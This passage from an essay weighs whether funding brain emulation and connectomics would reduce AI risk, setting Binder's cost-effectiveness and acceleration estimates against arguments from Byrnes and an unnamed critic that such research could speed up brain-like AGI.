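Cvitkovic estimated in 2022 that the world spent about $20 billion a year on neuroscience. About $4 billion a year went into developing neurotechnology for the brain and spinal cord, excluding drugs, though he thought this figure could be off by half. He found almost nothing aimed at getting the safest and most beneficial tools built first. The one clear exception was Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, which had raised $363 million and described its goal as merging humans with AI. Foresight's grants began in 2023.

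Binder puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards it, and probably no more than 5,000 work in overlapping fields.

These totals can't be compared directly. The $4 billion covers a whole industry, including devices for patients with paralysis or depression. Binder's figure covers a single technology, and much of that money pays for basic science with no connection to AI safety. Neither figure measures spending on neurotechnology intended to make AI safer. That amount is certainly small, but this may be because few people think neurotechnology can achieve that goal.

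Another $1 million for better electrodes would add little to what medical companies already spend. The same money could pay for several experiments on whether brain data makes an AI more honest, which a company selling implants has little reason to run. Cvitkovic also suggested cheap projects that commercial investors might overlook, such as a patent pool, which could stop a large company from buying up important inventions and shelving them. He thought the pool would cost less than $100,000 to start.

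Cvitkovic also argues that neurotechnology mostly doesn't compete with other AI safety work for talent, because it employs neurobiologists and biomedical engineers. This argument works well for implants and brain mapping, but it is weaker for training AI on brain data, which needs machine-learning researchers who could do other safety work. AE Studio's move from BCIs to alignment shows that some people can do both. Even when the staff don't overlap, the projects may compete for the same donors' money.

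### What would $100 million buy?

Binder estimates how much a $100 million investment in emulation, made before AGI, would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. He assumes that without restrictions on AI, emulations would arrive too late and cost too much to matter. His estimate therefore covers one scenario, in which AGI exists, governments agree to a global moratorium on developing it further, and researchers use the pause to build emulations.

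Binder first estimates how much time the money would save. If AGI is five years away, he expects the whole field to spend about $250 million before then. He thinks all that work would bring emulation forward by only one month, because AGI could quickly redo most of it. An extra $100 million would be about 30% of the total, so he credits it with saving 0.3 months. If AGI were ten years away, the $100 million would be a smaller share of a larger effort, and the estimate would be about the same.

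Saving 0.3 months matters only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. Suppose emulations take *T* months to build, the investment saves *Δ* months, and the moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. The improvement in the odds of finishing in time is then roughly:

improvement ≈ *Δ* × *h* × e^(−*hT*)

The investment helps most when the moratorium's expected length equals the building time, because a very stable moratorium would last long enough anyway and a very fragile one would collapse long before the emulations were finished. With *T* at 12 months and *Δ* at 0.3, the best possible improvement is about 0.9%. Binder uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

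He then makes two guesses. He gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that world politics would permit a moratorium, which makes 1% for both. Finally, he assumes that in this scenario, having emulations before the moratorium ended would reduce existential risk by 1,000 basis points, or 10 percentage points. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.) Multiplying these together gives:

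0.3% × 1% × 1,000 basis points = 0.03 basis points

That is a reduction in risk of about three in a million for $100 million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. The result depends heavily on the two 10% guesses:

| Chance emulations are useful | Chance of a moratorium, if they are | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.9 |
| 30% | 30% | 2.7 |
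| 50% | 50% | 7.5 |

A reader could reasonably hold any of these views, yet the figure in the last row is almost 300 times that in the first. Binder calls his estimate "deliberately very stylized", and it is more useful for showing what a supporter of emulation has to believe than for ranking it against other causes.

Binder gives a smaller investment a better score. He assumes that $10 million would save 0.15 months, half as much time as $100 million would. This raises the score to 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, which he thinks might be good enough to fund. At $1 billion, the score falls to 0.05. It makes sense that returns per dollar would fall as spending grows, because the best projects get money first and a field of 500 people can't hire and train quickly enough to spend a billion dollars well.

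But Binder doesn't explain the figure of 0.15 months. If he had estimated the time saved by the $10 million investment from its share of the field's spending, as he did for $100 million, it would be only about 0.04 months, and the investment would score about 0.4. Most of the smaller investment's advantage therefore comes from an assumption about how good the first few projects are, which a funder would have to check by looking at the projects.

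### What could change the answer?

A long pause that began before AGI would change Binder's calculation the most. His 12-month building time assumes that AGI is available to help. Without it, researchers would need the decades that Schons expects, and early funding could save years rather than days. If $100 million brought emulation forward by one year out of 20, for example, Binder's formula would give an improvement of up to 1.8%, twice the maximum in his own scenario. But the pause would have to be expected to last about 20 years, and governments would have to maintain it while AI became easier to build. Some supporters want to fund emulation while campaigning for a pause, which is more coherent than expecting emulation to arrive before AGI without one.

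Others hope that AI will speed up neuroscience enough for neurotechnology to arrive in time. AI has already made brain mapping much cheaper, and AGI might automate almost all the analysis. Schons doubts that these gains will multiply across the whole process, because it involves dozens of interdependent steps, and chemistry and physics limit the speed of many of them. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature. Binder thinks that even with superintelligent help and about $10 billion of equipment, a human emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year.

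AI-accelerated neuroscience would therefore shorten the wait for emulation after AGI, but emulation would still not come first. It would also reduce the value of many grants made today, since AGI could soon repeat the analysis they paid for. Physical data might keep its value longer, but a mouse connectome would help only if researchers had recorded the right molecules, and nobody yet knows which those are.

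The cheaper lo-fi models that Foresight prefers avoid most of these problems, and neither Schons's dates nor Binder's chip estimate applies to them. A team can train one on existing recordings and learn within a year or two whether it predicts behaviour in new situations. Accurate predictions would not show that the model shared anyone's values, for the reasons given earlier, but the funder would find out early if the project had failed and would lose little money. For a funder who expects AGI by 2029, a lo-fi model is a much better bet than contributing to the first human connectome.

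## Could this research make AI more dangerous?

Brain research could make AI more dangerous if it shows developers how the brain learns before anyone knows how to make brain-like AI safe. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks a project to emulate a human brain would probably do this. To make the emulation work, the researchers would have to understand the brain's learning methods. Somebody could then use those methods to build brain-like AGI, which learns as the brain does without copying any particular person. That would be easier than making a copy, because engineers could replace any part they didn't understand with something artificial. Byrnes therefore expects brain-like AGI to come first.

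### Can engineers copy a brain without understanding it?

The danger would be smaller if engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it works, by measuring how each neuron responds to its inputs, mapping the connections and running the result. Suppose the result simulated a kind, clever person and broke whenever anyone tried to alter it. Byrnes would welcome that, because many fast copies of the person could work on AI safety and nobody could turn the simulation into anything else. But if engineers understood how the copy worked, someone could give it a cortex ten times larger, or replace its drives with a single drive to raise a company's share price.

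The economist Robin Hanson argues that copying a brain without understanding how it works will eventually succeed. He reasons that evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly isolated from the rest. He adds that artificial ears already exploit this. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes (2023) quotes this argument and answers it with cases in which neurons turned out to be much stranger than it suggests.

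When young mammals suckle, for example, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. No synapses or electrical junctions link these neurons, so a wiring map would not explain how they synchronise. Researchers took decades to build a model that reproduced the pulses. In that 2008 model, the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue. These neurons were unusually easy to study, and the researchers knew what behaviour they were trying to reproduce, which a team copying a whole brain blindly often would not know.

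Another case is learned disgust. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food will avoid that food, but it won't if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. A new taste appears to start two chemical processes in the relevant neurons, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. A laboratory that recorded only the last few seconds of input would find the neurons' behaviour baffling. An emulation could manage without learned disgust, but Byrnes suspects that similar processes make it easier to recall an idea from three hours ago than one from yesterday, an ability that an emulated scientist would need.

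These cases show that copying a brain without understanding it is hard, though they don't rule it out. The fly model described earlier reproduced some feeding responses from little more than a wiring map. But it can't learn, which is the ability AI developers would most like to copy.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested skipping the biology and training a neural network to behave like a mouse filmed in a laboratory full of sensors. This is close to the lo-fi emulation that Foresight came to prefer. Byrnes worries about such a model only if it can work out things that nobody has worked out before, since language models already imitate what people know. Lo-fi emulation is therefore fairly safe to fund, but for the same reason it may not add much to existing AI.

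### Which part of the brain should come first?

Byrnes still wants more brain research, as long as it starts with the hypothalamus and brainstem. On his theory, these regions set innate drives such as hunger and compassion, among other functions, while the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms. The drives determine what a person finds rewarding, and the learning algorithms learn how to get it.

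He hopes researchers will understand the drives long before they understand the learning systems. If they understood the learning systems first, engineers would have algorithms powerful enough for AGI and might want to make it compassionate, but wouldn't know how.

Neuroscience is currently following the opposite order. Byrnes says that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the brain's learning systems. They ask how a reward changes what an animal has learned, whereas he wants to know how the brain calculates the reward. The cortex is also easier to understand because it repeats a similar design throughout. The circuits for drives consist of a few thousand small groups of neurons with different functions, and specialists work out about ten groups a year, a rate at which they would need centuries to finish.

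Connectomics could speed this up by showing which groups connect to which, helping specialists choose the most important ones to study. Byrnes thinks it would reveal much less about how the cortex learns. A map of the cortex mostly shows what one animal has learned and little about how it learned it, just as a trained AI model's parameters reveal little about the algorithm that trained it. Researchers have also mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and written tens of thousands of papers about the cortex, so a bigger map would add little.

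To identify which neurons produce compassion, researchers would need a brain map, data on which chemical signals each neuron uses, and follow-up experiments. Byrnes would prefer a map of the human brain, because human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

The plan also depends on AGI being similar enough to the brain to use human drives. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to level off before they transformed the world. If AGI grows out of language models instead, developers may have no obvious way to use a recipe for those drives.

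Byrnes sees a second benefit in connectomics. If a complete human connectome were already available when researchers worked out the brain's algorithms, they could start building an emulation at once. He doesn't think emulation would arrive before brain-like AGI, but it might arrive at nearly the same time. With luck and very good secrecy, emulations might even exist a few years before brain-like AGI. This approach could fail if the scan lacked something a copy needs. It could also fail if engineers understood most of the brain and filled the gaps with artificial parts, which could be good enough for AGI but not for copying a person.

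### The danger of a half-finished emulation

A 2026 essay makes a broader case against emulation research. Its author, who has published theoretical work on AI safety and is not a neuroscientist, agrees that a true emulation of a human would be extremely valuable but objects to what researchers would produce on the way. Long before they finished, they would have partial brain emulations, which reproduce some of what makes brains capable but not a whole person. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron could count.

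AI developers could use these partial emulations. While one team worked up from emulating a mouse to emulating a human, another could take the mouse model, enlarge its cortex many times over and train it like any other AI. The result might be very capable without sharing anyone's values. The critic therefore thinks solving almost all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of them (the figures are illustrative) would be quite bad. A project that makes real progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

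The critic considers several ways to avoid the dangerous stages and rejects them all. One large secret project could in theory go straight to a finished emulation, but the work would take many years and probably leak. A team could try to copy the brain without studying it, but any method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. A team could also leave out the learning rules, but the critic thinks the result would be only about as useful as a language model. The critic estimates that copies would have to stay accurate for many hours, and more probably a month, before a large team of them could do much to reduce the risk from AI.

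#### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Emulation teams will probably use machine learning to fill in what they can't measure. The critic objects that finding a component that works is much easier than finding the one the human brain uses. Suppose a team doesn't know how neurons change over several hours, so it trains a substitute until the emulation does well on tests. This makes the emulation more capable but less human. It might behave like the original person at first and then slowly turn into something else. The team would also have shown AI developers how to turn pieces of a brain into a better AI.

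This objection is strongest when the training rewards good performance. It is weaker when a team trains the substitute to match recordings from real neurons, which is closer to what Zanichelli and colleagues propose for filling gaps in human data. Even then, slightly wrong learning rules would remain a problem.

#### Where the argument might fail

The critic lists several exceptions:

- An emulation that reproduces only the brain's electrical activity, without learning, might turn out to be both easy and useful.
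- Some connectomics might do more good than harm.
- AI developers might find partial emulations harder to exploit than the critic expects.
- Another group might discover the brain's learning algorithms first. An emulation project would then reveal little that was new and dangerous, and could try to finish before anyone turned the discovery into a catastrophic AI.

One commenter replies that AI companies are improving their models quickly without any help from neuroscience, so leaks would hardly matter. The critic answers that emulation is worth pursuing only if the human brain can do something important that AI can't, and a successful project would put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could get at it. This is convincing if the purpose of an emulation is to outthink AI, but less so if the purpose is to have someone trustworthy, because an emulation no more capable than existing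 AI could still be useful for its values.

The critic gives no example of AI developers exploiting a partial emulation, and explains that neuroscience hasn't progressed far enough to be much use to them. This explanation is plausible, but it means nobody can test the argument until the research has become dangerous.

### Can funders tell which projects are safe?

In the comments on the essay, Byrnes agrees with its main point that a project aiming at full human emulation would probably do more harm than good, but he disagrees about connectomics. He accepts that even his ideal mapping project might bring AGI slightly closer, but thinks the chance is small and the likely gain for safety is worth the risk.

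His argument depends on whether developers need a piece of knowledge to build AGI. If they do, somebody will discover it anyway, and a safety researcher who publishes it early only speeds up AGI development. But developers can build a powerful learning system without knowing how the brain generates compassion, so nobody is likely to find that out in time unless someone funds the research.

The critic replies that many people have promised a lot of safety for a little extra capability, and the results have been bad. The critic adds that grantmakers did not foresee this and funded some of the harmful work. The critic compares a funder to a used-car buyer, who should shop elsewhere if they can't tell which car on the lot, if any, is good. Byrnes thinks this goes too far. He would set a very high bar for such projects but still judge each one on its merits.

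Byrnes's own experience partly supports the critic. He says almost everyone he can think of who is developing the most dangerous new kinds of AI describes the work as good for safety, and that most sincerely believe it. One researcher moved from an academic laboratory to an AI safety training programme and then to a safety non-profit, and Byrnes thinks the research was harmful at the beginning and at the end. If people with safety training make this mistake about their own work, a funder reading a short proposal could easily make it too.

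The critic would rather delay AGI through treaties, professional norms and social stigma, and use the time to make people more intelligent. Byrnes doubts that governments could stop basic AI research everywhere, so he wants slow projects like connectomics to start now. The critic also doubts that research can solve alignment if it avoids the question of how intelligence works. But the critic's main argument is about projects that aim at full emulation. The critic is unsure whether a connectome alone would help AI developers, and would largely defer to Byrnes on that question.

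### How much sooner would AGI arrive?

Binder's memo reaches a much less worrying conclusion. He estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day:

neuroscience's share of AI progress × the investment's share of yearly neuroscience spending × 1 year

3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The time left until AGI doesn't affect the answer, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but makes $100 million a smaller part of the total spent. Binder's estimates range from 0.2 to 4 days.

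The 7% is based on the assumption that the world spends $1–2 billion a year on neuroscience relevant to AI. The memo also gives figures from $0.5 billion to $4 billion for similar categories, but even the lowest would raise the central estimate only to about two days, so the 3% matters more.

Binder argues partly from history. He lists 20 major innovations in deep learning and finds that neuroscience directly inspired two: the original idea of a neural network, and convolutional networks, which process images. Five more have a weak connection to neuroscience. The other 13 have none, and they include the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also points out that relevant neuroscience gets about 2% as much money as AI research. If it contributed far more than 2% of AI progress, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding it.

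Many prominent researchers disagree. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, call neuroscience an important driver of AI progress and ask for more investment in research that combines the two fields. The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, but many of the others would benefit from that investment. Another signatory, David Sussillo, discusses how far the fields have since drifted apart in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). The article suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still contribute to AI in the long term.

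Some investors are now betting that neuroscience can advance AI. Flourish, a startup that wants to build brain-inspired AI that uses much less power, has raised $500 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The Astera Institute (2025) pledged more than $600 million over a decade to a new neuroscience programme. Two months later, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) committed over $1 billion over the next decade to AGI based on the brain. Astera expects its neuroscientists' findings to guide the AI team's models of the world.

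These sums are small beside Binder's figure of $100–200 billion a year for AI research, and they don't prove that the approach works. But they weaken his argument that the industry sees nothing worth buying. They also mean that well-funded teams are ready to use whatever emulation researchers publish, which was much less true when most of the innovations on his list appeared.

#### Is a day negligible?

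Binder's method also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation research speeds up AI as much as the average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. His high estimate gives neuroscience a 10% share of AI progress, based on a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that speeds up AI by five years. But researchers on an emulation project would be looking for this kind of discovery. If each dollar they spent were ten times as likely to find it as a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience, the high estimate would rise from four days to more than a month.

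Binder calls a day negligible, but the benefit he calculates for the same $100 million is also tiny, at 0.03 basis points of existential risk. If an extra year before AGI would lower that risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, losing 0.8 days would do more harm than the investment did good. Anyone who thinks time for safety research is valuable would probably put the benefit of a year well above that. On Binder's central figures, the acceleration could therefore make an already poor investment harmful.

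Besides bringing AGI sooner, neurotechnology research could increase the number of frontier AI developers that regulators have to watch. In an abstract posted by McCay (2026), Michael Bain, Allan McCay and Avinash Singh suggest that better brain data could help developers build models that need less data and energy. More companies and countries could then build frontier AI. The evidence so far is thin. The abstract cites an experiment in which researchers improved a language model's performance by using scalp recordings to adjust which words it attended to, but leaves open whether neurotechnology will advance AI in any fundamental way.

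Cheaper AI would do the most damage during a pause, when governments would be trying to stop anyone from building AGI. Emulation would also have the best chance of being useful during a long pause. If AGI arrives within a few years by other means, brain research will probably come too late to do much harm.

### Choosing between three projects

Suppose a funder could pay for a connectome of the hypothalamus, a model of how the cortex learns, or a full emulation project.

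Byrnes would choose to map the hypothalamus. The critic worries that publishing any connectome makes partial emulations easier to build, and doubts that this one would help much with alignment. Binder's figures suggest little danger, but he also expects most brain research from before AGI to be obsolete soon after it. A funder who finds Byrnes's theory plausible could limit the risk by funding maps of only the hypothalamus and brainstem, but would then have to give up the hope that emulation and brain-like AGI arrive at about the same time. Some risk would remain, because cheaper microscopes and better tracing software work just as well on the cortex. For example, Collins's Foresight grant paid for a general X-ray mapping method that he tested on mouse cortex. Byrnes has called this approach an intriguing outsider among mapping methods.

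The cortex model is the easiest to turn down. Byrnes and the critic both think knowledge of the brain's main learning algorithm would be dangerous, and Flourish and Astera have far more money to look for it than a small charity could add. Binder would worry less because he thinks neuroscience contributes little to AI, but that is not a reason to fund more neuroscience.

None of the three would support a $100 million emulation project under present conditions. Byrnes and the critic expect it to do harm, and Binder expects it to achieve too little. The project would make more sense during a long and secure pause, or if somebody else had already discovered how the cortex learns. Foresight's latest call invites proposals for both cheaper connectomics and high-fidelity emulation under one heading, but if Byrnes is right, reviewers should judge the two very differently.
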